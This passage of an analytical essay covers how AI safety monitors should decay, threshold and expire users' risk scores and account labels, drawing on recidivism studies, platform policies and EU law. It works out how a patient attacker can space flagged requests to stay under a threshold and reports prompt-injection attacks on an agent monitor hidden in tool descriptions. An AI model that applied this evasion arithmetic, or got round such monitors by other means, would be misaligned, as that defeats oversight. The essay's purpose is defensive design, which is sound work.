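With a 30-day half-life, the score barely distinguishes the attacker from the innocent user. The attacker can raise 21 flags a year without reaching the threshold, and the innocent user raises about 18 by accident. Her average score is less than one standard deviation below the threshold of 3, so she often crosses it. If the elevated state ends only when the score drops below 2, she spends even more time in it, between 20% and 52% of the year.

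The two shorter half-lives do her almost no harm, and the 7-day one delays the attacker seven times as long as the other. On these figures, 7 days is clearly the better choice.

The share of time she spends above the threshold depends only on the product of r and h. If a better classifier halved her rate of false flags, r, the company could double the half-life, h, without increasing that share. The attacker would then have to wait twice as long, assuming the better classifier still flags the attacker's steps.

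### False flags that arrive together

The table treats false flags as independent, so it understates their effect on people whose flags come in bursts, such as a security researcher testing malware or a novelist working on a poisoning scene. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the company's monitors may affect developers and security professionals while it calibrates its classifiers.

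Suppose the honest user raises the same number of false flags as before, but in bursts of four, about 80 days apart. Her average score stays the same, but its variance quadruples. The share of time her score is 3 or above rises to 0.5% with a 1-day half-life, 4.8% with a 7-day half-life and 29% with a 30-day half-life.

For someone in this position, the length of each restriction probably matters more than the yearly share. Four flags in an afternoon bring the score to about 4. If the exit threshold is 2, the restriction lasts until the score halves, which takes one half-life (a day, a week or a month).

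A monitor can limit the damage by capping what one conversation adds to the account's score, for instance at 2 points. Four false flags about the same poisoning scene would then leave the novelist below the threshold. The cap would also help an attacker who worked in a single conversation, so the monitor would need a separate session score to catch such attacks.

Verifying users' identity, as OpenAI's Trusted Access programme does, gives a company a reason to treat the same flags differently for different users. This helps people with a recognised profession and the right documents, but does little for novelists.

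### The few published tests of decay rates

Few published tests change only the decay rate, and none seem to do so for a chatbot's account-level score. FinHarness's developers set its decay factors by hand, and Corll varied how much persistence counts rather than how fast old flags fade. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* varied the decay rate, but for records that count in a user's favour.

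The closest test is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which simulates a large company's computer systems. Its monitor keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. A new signal of strength w changes the score from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of strength 0.5 raise a score of 0 to 0.75. The paper tests half-lives of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours for the score, each in three simulated worlds.

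False alarms rose from 9.7 a day at the shortest half-life to 120 a day at the longest, partly because the alarm threshold stayed the same while the scores grew. The share of attacks found within a budget of ten false alarms a day is more informative, because each half-life gets its own threshold. That share fell from 56% to 33%. With a half-life of 6 hours, the paper's usual setting, a larger set of runs gave 49%.

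This is decent evidence that a score with a long half-life can accumulate harmless noise faster than signs of an attack, but weak evidence that a safety monitor should use a half-life of one hour. One hour was the shortest value tested, so a shorter one might have scored better. The study's core runs also covered only 36 hours, too short to include an attack spread over weeks, which is the one case where a long half-life should help. The paper recommends a separate detector for slow attacks instead of a longer half-life.

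### Raising the threshold along with the half-life

Raising the threshold makes a long half-life less of a burden on honest users. With a half-life of 30 days, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 cuts the honest user's share of time above it from 20% to about 0.2%, a factor of more than a hundred. It also shortens the attacker's minimum gap from 17.5 days to 7.9, but that is a factor of only a little over two.

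The trade-off is this favourable because scores quickly become rarer the further they are above the average. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, similarly shows that if the underlying risk follows a bell curve around its normal level, the upper bound on the chance of a false flag falls exponentially as the threshold rises, while detection takes longer.

However, a threshold of 6 lets an attacker trigger six flags almost at once without reaching it, instead of three. A task with five flagged steps would never reach the threshold, so keeping a score would not help the monitor catch it.

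### A fast score and a slow score

The monitor can keep two scores for each account and restrict the user when either reaches its threshold. Suppose the fast score has a half-life of 1 day and a threshold of 3, and the slow score has a half-life of 30 days and a threshold of 6. The fast score catches bursts of flags. With the slow score added, an attacker must leave about 7.9 days between flags to avoid restriction, up from 14 hours with the fast score alone. The honest user's slow score still averages 2.2, well below 6.

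The attacker can still begin quickly. In a task with twelve flagged steps, the first six take less than two days, because the slow score has not yet filled up. The other six take more than six weeks.

| Design | Honest user's time restricted, single flags | Honest user's time restricted, bursts of four | Sustainable gap | Twelve flagged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-day half-life, threshold 3 | Practically none | 0.5% | 14 hours | 5 days |
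| 7-day half-life, threshold 3 | Under 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.1 days | 37 days |
| Both scores: 1 day at 3, 30 days at 6 | 0.2% | About 6% | 7.9 days | 48 days |

(The restricted time here counts only the hours at or above a threshold, without a lower exit threshold.)

The pair improves on a single 7-day score by less than it first appears. It delays the attacker by eleven more days, but honest users spend slightly more time restricted. Its main advantage is that it treats a single bad afternoon more gently. Four false flags raise the fast score to 4, which halves by the next day, and leave the slow score at 4, below its threshold of 6. A user would need two such bursts within about 30 days to reach that threshold. The two thresholds can also have different consequences. A burst may need an immediate pause, but a person can take a day to review a slow score that has built up over weeks.

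The slow score is also more sensitive to differences between users. A customer who sends 200 messages a day, four times as many as the honest heavy user, would have an average slow score of 8.7 and spend most of the year restricted. The company would have to either raise the slow threshold for everyone to accommodate customers like this one, which would let every attacker do more before being restricted, or set separate thresholds for different kinds of account.

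Security software already tracks risk over several time windows at once. Splunk, which companies use to search their logs for signs of an attack, describes three alerts that run side by side. The first adds up risk scores over 24 hours and triggers at 100. The second looks for events from three different data sources over 3 days. The third looks for several attack tactics (broad types of activity, such as gaining extra privileges) over 7 days. Splunk's default rule requires more than three tactics.

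The longer alerts count how many different categories were flagged instead of the total number of flags, which seems a good idea for a safety monitor too. A nurse's false flags are probably all about overdoses, so a year of them would still count as one category. Someone who asks about explosives, then security patrols, then how to avoid leaving traces would soon reach three. But an attacker whose whole task falls into one category would never trigger such a rule, so the rule can only supplement a score.

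The same approach works at much shorter timescales. By default, *ClawSentry* assigns an agent a higher frequency-risk level after 10 calls to one tool within five seconds, and a lower one after 20 calls within a minute. Operators can change these limits.

### Starting from the attack to catch

A designer can also choose an attack rate and derive the decay from it. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM, the method that steadily subtracts from the score as new evidence adds to it, gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes the designer knows how the evidence is distributed before and during an attack.

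For flags that arrive at random, the calculation is short. If honest users raise r₀ flags a day and an attacker raises r₁, and each flag adds 1 point, the best drain in points per day is

drain = (r₁ − r₀) / ln(r₁ / r₀).

If an honest user raises 0.05 false flags a day and an attacker raises one flag a day, the drain is 0.32 points a day, so a flag takes about three days to disappear. Catching an attacker who raises one flag a week requires a lower drain of 0.09 points a day, and a flag then takes eleven days to disappear. The drain always lies between the honest user's flag rate and the attacker's, so the honest user's score tends to fall and the attacker's tends to rise.

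This method is weak against attackers who adapt. Someone who slows down to one flag every four days evades detection under the 0.32-point drain, even though the monitor was optimal against the attack its designer expected. The formula is most useful for showing which attacks a monitor with a given drain will miss.

### Slower decay for graver flags

Different kinds of flags can have different half-lives. False flags raise an honest user's average score in proportion to their rate multiplied by their half-life, so a kind of flag that is false one-thirtieth as often can have a half-life thirty times as long and add the same amount to the average. Suppose a rule that detects working malware in a request wrongly flags the honest user once in 600 days. With a 30-day half-life, its 1-point flags add 0.07 to her average, the same amount as her ordinary flags add with a one-day half-life.

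This argument concerns how reliable a flag is, not how serious the potential harm is. A classifier for biological weapons may mistake a student's homework for a threat. Giving its flags a long half-life because the potential harm is serious would keep many biology students in an elevated-risk state. Quick human review is better suited to flags that are serious but unreliable.

Fail2Ban's settings vary widely by type of offence. By default, it bans for 10 minutes after five failures within 10 minutes. Programs it recognises as collecting email addresses for spam are banned for 48 hours after a single match.

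With exponential decay, the monitor needs one running total for each half-life and adds these totals to get the score. Two or three half-lives are manageable. With twenty categories, each with its own half-life, the company would need far more data on false flags than it is likely to have, and it couldn't easily explain to a user when a restriction would end.

### Longer restrictions for repeat offences

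Fail2Ban can also double the length of a ban each time it bans the same address again. If the first ban lasts 10 minutes, the eleventh lasts about a week. The doubling stops after twenty earlier bans, when a ban lasts about 20 years, or sooner if the administrator sets a lower maximum.

Escalation mainly makes it harder to find the threshold by experimenting, because an attacker has to cross it several times and each crossing brings a more severe restriction than the last. It has no effect on an attacker who already stays below the threshold, because that person is never restricted.

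The count of earlier restrictions can harm honest users if it becomes another score that never fades. Suppose the user whose false flags come in bursts every 80 days is restricted for one day the first time and twice as long each time after that. Her seventh restriction, after about a year and a half, lasts 64 days, and from then on she is restricted most of the time.

So the count needs to expire too. Fail2Ban deletes stored bans after 24 hours by default, according to *JAIL.CONF(5)*, so an attacker who stays away for more than a day can presumably start again from the shortest ban. A safety monitor would need something between one day and forever, such as forgetting a restriction after 90 days without another. That still wouldn't help the user in the example, whose bursts are 80 days apart on average, so restrictions also need a maximum length.

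### RATION, which loosens the threshold instead

Some monitors become more lenient after they intervene. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that protects agents from instructions planted in web pages, files and other outside material. It enforces strict limits taken from the user's request, such as who may receive an email. It also tracks how many tool calls an agent makes, how many of them change something or contact someone, and how much text the agent processes. These counts build up over one task and don't decay.

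The threshold for each count comes from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks, and by default is their 95th percentile. About 5% of ordinary runs will therefore exceed any given threshold, and up to 15% will exceed at least one of the three. Blocking calls at that rate would be far too harsh, so when a run exceeds a threshold, RATION holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value.

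An agent with a threshold of 10 calls would get its next interruptions after 15, 22 and 33 calls. It would get six interruptions in 100 calls. With a fixed threshold, RATION would interrupt every call from the eleventh onwards.

On the AgentDyn test collection, adding these cumulative thresholds reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecommunications tasks in DTap, another test collection, successful attacks stayed at 6.4% with or without the thresholds. Most of RATION's protection came from the strict limits and a list of permitted tools.

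The attack success rate varied by less than half a percentage point between thresholds set at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum. This is reassuring for anyone who has to choose a threshold with little data, but it may also mean that asking an agent to think again helps at almost any point.

Loosening makes sense in RATION because Du and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy and that outside text has misled the agent. One reminder may be enough to get the agent back on task, and if it carries on after several, the task was probably longer than usual. The same rule would reward persistence in a person who is deliberately testing a monitor. With a 7-day half-life, raising the threshold from 3 to 4.5 shortens the attacker's minimum gap between flags from 4.1 days to 2.5, and a second increase shortens it to 1.6. An account-level score should therefore loosen only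 after a reviewer has found that the flags were false.

### Thresholds that an attacker can't calculate

An attacker has to know the threshold to calculate the minimum gap. Fail2Ban can add a random amount of time to each ban so that networks of hijacked computers can't calculate when it ends, and a monitor could similarly randomize its threshold. Suppose each account gets a random threshold between 2.5 and 3.5. To be certain of staying below it, an attacker has to assume it is 2.5, which lengthens the minimum gap from 4.1 days to 5.2 with a 7-day half-life.

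A 27% longer wait is a small gain, and it burdens honest users. Two people with identical histories would get different treatment for no reason the company could give them. The threshold also has to stay the same for a long time. If the monitor drew a new one for every message, it would soon draw one below 2.6 for a user with that score, and the elevated state would switch on and off at random.

Hiding the score from users is simpler and treats everyone alike. *Injection Scoring & Trajectory Detection*, the documentation of a filter for requests to language models, explains that a blocked user sees only a general message about content policy. If the filter returned the exact score, an attacker could adjust a request and find the threshold in a few tries. The security team can still read the detailed scores in the log. Users who want to appeal would need to know which of their messages raised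 the flags, but not the score.

### Testing a setting before it affects anyone

The easiest way to test a half-life and threshold is to replay past traffic. If a company has kept the time, type and account of each flag, it can recalculate every score under dozens of half-lives and thresholds in an afternoon, without reading any conversations. The replay has to cover several half-lives, because a score that starts at zero reaches only half its long-run average after one half-life and 87.5% after three. Thirty days of traffic would therefore make a 30-day half-life look about twice as lenient as it is.

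A replay also can't show how a restriction would change the traffic that follows it.

The next step is shadow running, in which the monitor scores live traffic and records what it would have done, but restricts nobody. This tests the current classifier on current users, and reviewers can read some of the cases where the monitor would have restricted someone. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor would restrict fewer than one in a thousand honest users in a month, the company needs to observe about 3,000 honest users for a month and find that it would have restricted none of them.

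Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, written for engineers who keep online services running, offers four measures for judging the results: precision, recall, detection time (how long an alert takes to arrive) and reset time (how long it continues after the problem is over). Reset time is easy to overlook, but it depends directly on the half-life.

The company running a safety monitor also needs figures for each user. If 1% of honest users were restricted all year and the rest never, honest users would be restricted for an average of 1% of the year, which looks acceptable. The company should look separately at its heaviest users and at professions likely to raise false flags, and record the longest restriction as well as the average.

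*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a score that needs such a check. The system is meant to detect people who copy a language model by sending it large numbers of questions. Each question gets 0.20 points, plus 0.15 if it has at least eight tokens, plus up to 0.15 for words such as "explain", plus a term that grows with the number of questions in the session. The threshold is 0.6. With the paper's settings and an expected attack of 1,000 questions, every question of at least eight tokens exceeds the threshold after about 360 questions, whatever its topic. The consequence is mild because the system only adds a distracting remark to its answer, but if it imposed a pause instead, the heaviest users would be locked out.

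Many systems set the threshold from harmless traffic. *TrajGuard* (2026), which checks a model's internal activity as the model generates text, sets it at the 99.5th percentile of harmless scores and runs a second model only after the score stays above the threshold for three steps in a row. The three-step rule helps less than it might seem, because the score is a moving average and neighbouring values are nearly the same.

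A company can also start by setting a maximum rate of missed detections. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* shows how to choose the threshold that raises the fewest alarms while staying below that rate. When the maximum was low, false alarms were common. The method needs labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, and a company is unlikely to have many examples of patient attackers, because the successful ones never reached a threshold.

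The attacker's side of the test therefore has to rely on calculation and on people paid to attack the system. The minimum gap gives the delay for flagged steps. Testers can measure how many steps raise a flag, and they should know the rules when they do. On the DTap telecommunications tasks, ordinary attacks on RATION succeeded 6.4% of the time, while attacks from a search program that used knowledge of the system succeeded 15.7% of the time. Most of the program's successful attacks hid instructions in the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION was built to trust. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the figure fell to 1.2%.

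Even a well-tested threshold goes out of date. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* chose thresholds on three simulated worlds, aiming for ten false alarms a day, and applied them to seven others. One of the best detectors still found 71% of attacks but averaged 10.9 false alarms a day and exceeded ten in three of the seven worlds.

The paper reports larger shifts in real data. A malware detector with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, although its ability to rank files by danger had barely changed. If a safety monitor's false positive rate also rose to 6.2 times its intended level and stayed there, the honest heavy user's average score with a 7-day half-life would rise from 0.5 to about 3.1. She would be over the threshold half the time without changing her behavior. The company should therefore track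 how many users enter the elevated state each week and investigate any sudden rise.

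## When a label should last

Most of the restrictions discussed so far end automatically once the flags stop, but a mistaken permanent label lasts until the user complains and someone at the company agrees. Companies still use permanent labels, and for some conduct they have good reasons.

A label has three parts that can last for different lengths of time: the restriction, the extra weight that a past violation carries in later decisions, and the stored record. A company could lift a restriction after a month, treat any new violation more severely for two years, and keep the record a little longer in case the user sues. Many arguments for permanent labels justify a long duration for only one of these parts.

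### The case for permanence

Some harms are so grave that a company may prefer restricting many harmless people to letting one dangerous person back in. Suppose people caught planning a mass attack have a one in 1,000 chance of trying again in a given year. That risk might be enough to justify restricting them, though it would be too small to justify a restriction for most other violations.

The argument still depends on a comparison with other users. If someone with a clean record were just as likely to plan an attack, the same reasoning would justify restricting everyone. Grave harm is therefore a reason to keep a label for as long as the old violation predicts a new one even slightly, which may be decades but isn't necessarily forever. It is also a reason to keep the label narrow. Someone who asked for help with a nerve agent could permanently lose the model's help with chemistry but still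 use the model to translate letters.

A confirmed violation is a better basis for a lasting label than suspicion. But even a confirmed violation becomes weaker evidence over time of what the person will do next, so it justifies keeping a record more than it justifies continuing to restrict the person.

Repeat offences show that earlier penalties didn't work, if each offence was real. Suppose a person reviews every flag and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones, and the company closes an account after three confirmed violations, or strikes. The honest heavy user, with about 18 false flags a year, would get a wrongful strike every 2.7 years on average. If strikes never expired, she would lose her account after about eight years. If they expired after a year, she would have about a 0.6% chance of getting three in any given year.

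Attackers also can't wait out a permanent label, although a patient attacker who stays below the threshold never gets one. A labeled attacker can often open another account, while an honest user is more likely to have a single account with years of work in it. To keep banned users from returning, OpenAI may ban their other accounts and tries to detect and stop new ones. The label then applies to the person rather than to one account, which makes it more effective against attackers and more harmful when it is wrong.

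### The case against permanence

Wrongful labels accumulate if they never expire. Suppose a service wrongly labels 1,000 people a day. If labels last 90 days, the number of people with a wrongful label levels off at about 90,000. If labels are permanent, the number reaches about 365,000 after a year, minus the few removed on appeal, and keeps growing.

Appeals may remove few labels. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. That is one appeal for every 28 bans, and about 3.3% of the appeals succeeded.

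These figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. If the appealed bans were typical, about 47,000 were. The number could be lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. It could also be higher if reviewers rejected appeals they should have granted. The bans also include people who used Claude from unsupported countries and presumably many throwaway accounts whose owners saw no point in appealing. Appeals reversed only about one ban in 850. An expiry date would also help wrongly banned users who never appeal.

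People and circumstances change too. A 15-year-old who is fixated on school shootings for a month may be a nurse at 25. Sometimes someone else had broken into the account, and the account holder did nothing wrong. OpenAI asks people who appeal a warning or closure for the dates of any suspected unauthorised access.

Permanent labels can also be out of proportion to the offence if minor and serious violations both lead to permanent account closure. Users who expect to get their accounts back have a reason to follow the rules. Permanent closure removes that reason and gives them an incentive to open another account under a false name.

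### Suspicion and findings

Even a very high risk score is weak grounds for a permanent label if no one has reviewed the flags behind it. A novelist working on one poisoning scene may trigger 40 flags, all with the same innocent explanation. The fortieth flag adds as many points to the score as the first but almost no new evidence.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a useful test case because few people would object to a permanent ban for a confirmed offence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports early results from a new image classifier that OpenAI offers to other organisations. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

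The two companies measured different things, and some cases without a ban may have involved violations that called for a milder response. But if invideo AI had automatically banned the user in every flagged case, it would have issued four times as many bans.

OpenAI also estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. That would mean nearly half of the existing tool's flags were unnecessary. A permanent label based on one of those flags would remain even after the tool was replaced.

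A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, describes how such a mistake might happen. The writer, who says they use ChatGPT only for programming, lost access to their account over an alleged child-safety violation. They suspect the cause was a chat-moderation bot they had built, whose instructions included a policy on what to delete. The suspension email mentioned an earlier warning that the writer says they never received.

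Nobody has confirmed this account, and an actual offender could write the same post. But the suggested cause is plausible, because instructions for detecting abuse use many of the same words as abuse. A reviewer who read the instructions would probably notice the difference quickly.

Before a user gets a lasting label, the reviewer should read the messages in context, decide which rule the user broke and record the evidence so that a colleague can check it. Hiding the risk score until the reviewer decides would also help, since a high score can make an ambiguous message look worse. A company that keeps no conversations can't carry out this review, so its monitor should impose only temporary restrictions.

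### How long a past violation predicts another

The best public evidence on repeat violations comes from outside AI. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) studied 6,026 editors of the English Wikipedia after their first temporary block. Volunteer moderators had blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit wars, in which editors keep undoing each other's changes. The median block lasted one day.

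Within a week, 15.4% of the editors had received another block, and within six months 38.5% had. About 52% received one eventually, after a median of 32 days. (The paper's introduction gives 18% for six months, but that can't be right if half of the 52% received their second block within 32 days.)

These figures are enough to estimate how the risk changed with time:

| Time since the first block | Editors who received a second block | Average daily risk for those without one yet |
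|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 7 | 15% | 2.4% |
| Days 8 to 32 | 11% | 0.5% |
| Day 33 to six months | 12% | 0.12% |

The daily risk was about 20 times higher in the first week than in the later months, but an old block still predicted new ones. Among editors active for the same number of months, those with an earlier block were much more likely to receive another than those with a clean record were to receive their first.

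Longer blocks didn't seem to work better. Editors blocked for more than a day were about as likely to reoffend as those blocked for a day or less, but more of them left Wikipedia within a month (30%, compared with 24%). This is only a correlation. Moderators presumably gave longer blocks for worse behaviour, and if those editors were already more likely to reoffend, that could hide a deterrent effect.

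Predicting which individual editors would reoffend was hard. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained a simple model on how long editors had been members and how they interacted with others. It correctly predicted whether an editor would reoffend within six months 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They advise against using such models for moderation. A company that tried to reserve permanent labels for people who would reoffend would probably mislabel many people.

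Criminologists have found a similar decline over much longer periods. *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2006) used police records of people born in Philadelphia in 1958. After six or seven years without an offence, the risk for people with a record was close to, but still slightly above, the risk for people without one. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) looked at people in New York who were first arrested at age 18. Their risk of another arrest fell to the arrest risk of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years if the first arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary.

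Online platforms have chosen much shorter periods. YouTube's strikes expire after 90 days, and it removes a channel that collects three within that time. Under the system Xbox introduced in 2023, strikes stay on a player's record for six months, and a player who collects eight is suspended from its social features for a year. Meta reported in the same year that nearly 80% of users with few strikes didn't break its rules again in the next 60 days. That figure supports leniency after a first offence, but it doesn't cover what happens after day 60, which a company would need to know to choose between an expiry of three months and one of a year.

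An AI service cannot simply copy any of these periods, because insulting another editor, committing a robbery and asking a model for help with malware are different acts by different people. The shape of the decline is more likely to apply to an AI service than its speed.

### From a falling rate to a time-to-live

A company with its own data on repeat violations could use them to set a TTL for the restriction. It makes sense to continue a restriction as long as

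extra daily risk of a violation × harm prevented > daily cost to the user.

The extra risk is the labelled user's risk minus an ordinary user's. Suppose a restriction causes a user 1 unit of inconvenience a day, and a violation it prevents would do 500 units of harm. The restriction is then worthwhile as long as the extra risk is above 1/500, or 0.2% a day. If users behaved like the Wikipedia editors and ordinary users' risk were negligible, the TTL would end in the second month.

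If the violation would do 50,000 units of harm, the restriction would be worthwhile until the extra risk fell below 0.002% a day. The Wikipedia figures show only that the risk would take more than six months to fall that far. The units are guesswork, and a company could choose them to justify almost any TTL. But writing them down would at least force it to explain why one kind of violation leads to a month's restriction and another to ten years.

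Blumstein and Nakamura's benchmark is simpler, because it ends the label when the person's risk matches that of comparable people. It does not require measuring harm, but it keeps a label for years even when the extra risk is tiny and the offence minor.

The reoffending rate among labelled users can fall even if nobody reforms. Suppose 30% of them have a 3% daily risk of reoffending, the other 70% have a 0.1% daily risk, and nobody changes. The average risk starts at 0.97% a day. After 120 days it has fallen to 0.14% among users who haven't reoffended, because most of the risky ones already have. This makes little difference when setting a TTL, because about 99% of the users who are still clean after 120 days belong to the low-risk group, and the company can relax the restriction whether or not anyone has reformed.

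It matters much more whether the quiet period was a real test. There are several reasons why it might not have been:

- The person left. In the Wikipedia study, 30% of the editors stopped commenting within six months, a third of them during the block itself. If none of those who left had received a second block first, the share of reoffenders among those who stayed was 55%, not 38.5%.
- The person couldn't reoffend. Someone with a paused account has no chance to break the rules, so a pause shouldn't count as good behaviour.
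- Nobody noticed. A second block requires a second discovery, and an attacker who learned from the first one may be harder to catch. A clean record can mean that the person has stopped, or that they have become more careful.

The Wikipedia study also left out the people most like determined attackers. It covered only editors who had been active for at least a month and had written at least eight comments before their first block, and it excluded spam and vandalism. Of 18,909 users whose first block was for one of the four offences studied, 6,026 remained, mostly people with some attachment to Wikipedia. Someone who opens an account solely to misuse it lacks that attachment, so their risk may not fall in the same way.

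A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning users who commit minor violations to restrictions of one week or four, then comparing how many reoffend after they regain access. With random assignment, worse offenders would not get longer penalties and skew the comparison. The experiment would be too dangerous for grave violations, so decisions about long restrictions for those will have to rely more on judgement.

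### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. According to its help page on these measures, OpenAI may close an account if violations continue after a warning. The page also mentions some closures without describing any earlier step. Discussing a sensitive topic isn't by itself a reason for closure. In choosing a penalty, OpenAI considers legal requirements, how severe the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. The page gives no date after which an old warning stops counting.

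OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. When someone tries to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), ChatGPT shows a warning about the consequences, Newsroom America reports. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

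On an older page, OpenAI says it reports all uploads of CSAM and all requests for it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects such reports, and immediately bans the accounts. The two descriptions seem to conflict on users who only request CSAM. OpenAI may still immediately ban people who upload it and use the warnings for people who search for it. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI named uploading CSAM as an example of a violation serious enough to end an account.

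A 24-hour pause lets the company stay in contact with a person who might accept help, while a ban ends that contact and does nothing to stop them from searching elsewhere. A short pause also does much less damage than a ban if the classifier made a mistake. OpenAI developed the approach with specialists, including two researchers who had evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The pause works only if the violation still counts after access returns, because otherwise the person could try again every day and face only another 24-hour pause.

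Anthropic's new rule on cruelty to its models concerns a much less certain harm. Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that the rule took effect on 12 November 2026 and prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". Anthropic intends it only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and research on the models are still allowed. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

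Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly mention bans, as Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, although the headline of Kimmins's article suggests that offenders are banned. The main enforcement tool is Claude's ability to end a conversation, which it has had since August 2025. Relying on this tool seems about right. Kimmins notes that it isn't clear how Anthropic will distinguish frustration from gratuitous cruelty. A lasting label would depend on that unreliable judgement, and the harm is also very uncertain. Ending the conversation stops the behaviour immediately, and a user whom Claude misjudged can start again in a new chat.

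### Consequences that outlast the label

Some responses to a violation can't expire. Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (July 2026) that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence. OpenAI can restore the account if the ban was a mistake, but it can't undo the notification.

Police referrals can have worse effects. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it doesn't require the user to have stated a target, a method and a time. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, but published no breakdown, so outsiders don't know how many concerned real threats and can't judge whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC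 in the second half of 2025.

OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about online child sexual exploitation. If a company shares a signal and later finds that it was false, deleting its own record isn't enough, because other companies may already have acted on the signal. The sender should include an expiry date with each signal and send a correction when it withdraws a signal.

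A decaying score is a poor basis for any of these steps. A person should read the conversation before a company contacts parents or the police, but the company shouldn't wait for certainty. If someone may be about to kill people, a review that takes a week could be a worse mistake than a false report, so the company needs reviewers available at night and at weekends.

### What European law requires

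European law restricts permanent labels in several ways, but none of the main rules sets a number of days.

Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, a company may keep data that identifies a person for "no longer than is necessary" for the data's purpose. If a label is meant to prevent new violations, the company should be able to explain why a record of an old violation still helps it do that. Data on repeat violations would help it make that case. But people can disagree about what is "necessary". A permanent ban requires a permanent record of whom the company has banned, so if the ban is justified, the record probably is too.

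Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

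Losing access to a chatbot may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A one-day pause probably isn't, but a permanent ban might be for someone who depends on the service for work. Having a person approve whatever the software recommends may not avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A risk score that effectively determines whether a user keeps an account might be treated similarly.

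Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to suspend users "for a reasonable period of time" if they frequently post manifestly illegal content and have been warned. The platform has to consider the number of illegal posts, their share of the user's total posts, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the user's intent. Considering both the number and the share protects people who post a lot, while preventing users from offsetting illegal posts simply by adding legal ones.

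Article 23 has little direct effect on private conversations with a chatbot, because it applies to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information and make it available to the public. Anthropic's reports under the law cover only certain features of Claude.ai. The measures in OpenAI's 2024 report include disabling shared links to conversations, removing customised chatbots from its public store and removing forum posts. The article also doesn't ban permanent closure outright, and the law's introduction lets platforms set stricter measures for serious crimes, such as those involving CSAM.

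Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a form of social scoring in which AI systems evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A risk score that limits someone's use of the service where the flags arose is probably outside the ban if the limits are proportionate. Selling the score to employers or landlords would be much harder to defend. Proportionality could also matter within the service, for example if an AI system permanently excluded people over a few minor flags that nobody had reviewed. This is an interpretation of the text, and a court could draw the line elsewhere.

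### Appeals

If a violation counts towards a heavier penalty next time, the user needs a way to remove it even after the restriction ends. A review of a 24-hour pause, for example, may well take longer than the pause. OpenAI lets users request a review of warnings, suspensions and closures, usually through a link in the email announcing the decision. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to keep a free complaints system open for at least six months after a decision and to have qualified staff supervise the outcome.

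Appealing is harder when OpenAI removes the flagged conversation, because the user has to argue about messages they can no longer read. There are good reasons not to leave abusive material in someone's account, but the company could describe the request in a sentence, name the rule it applied, and keep the conversation, visible only to reviewers, until the appeal deadline passes.

The Wikipedia study offers some evidence that successful appeals do little harm. Moderators shortened the blocks of 15% of the users, and those users were significantly less likely to reoffend, although the median reduction was only 22 hours. Users who apologised also reoffended less, while those who aggressively questioned the decision reoffended somewhat more.

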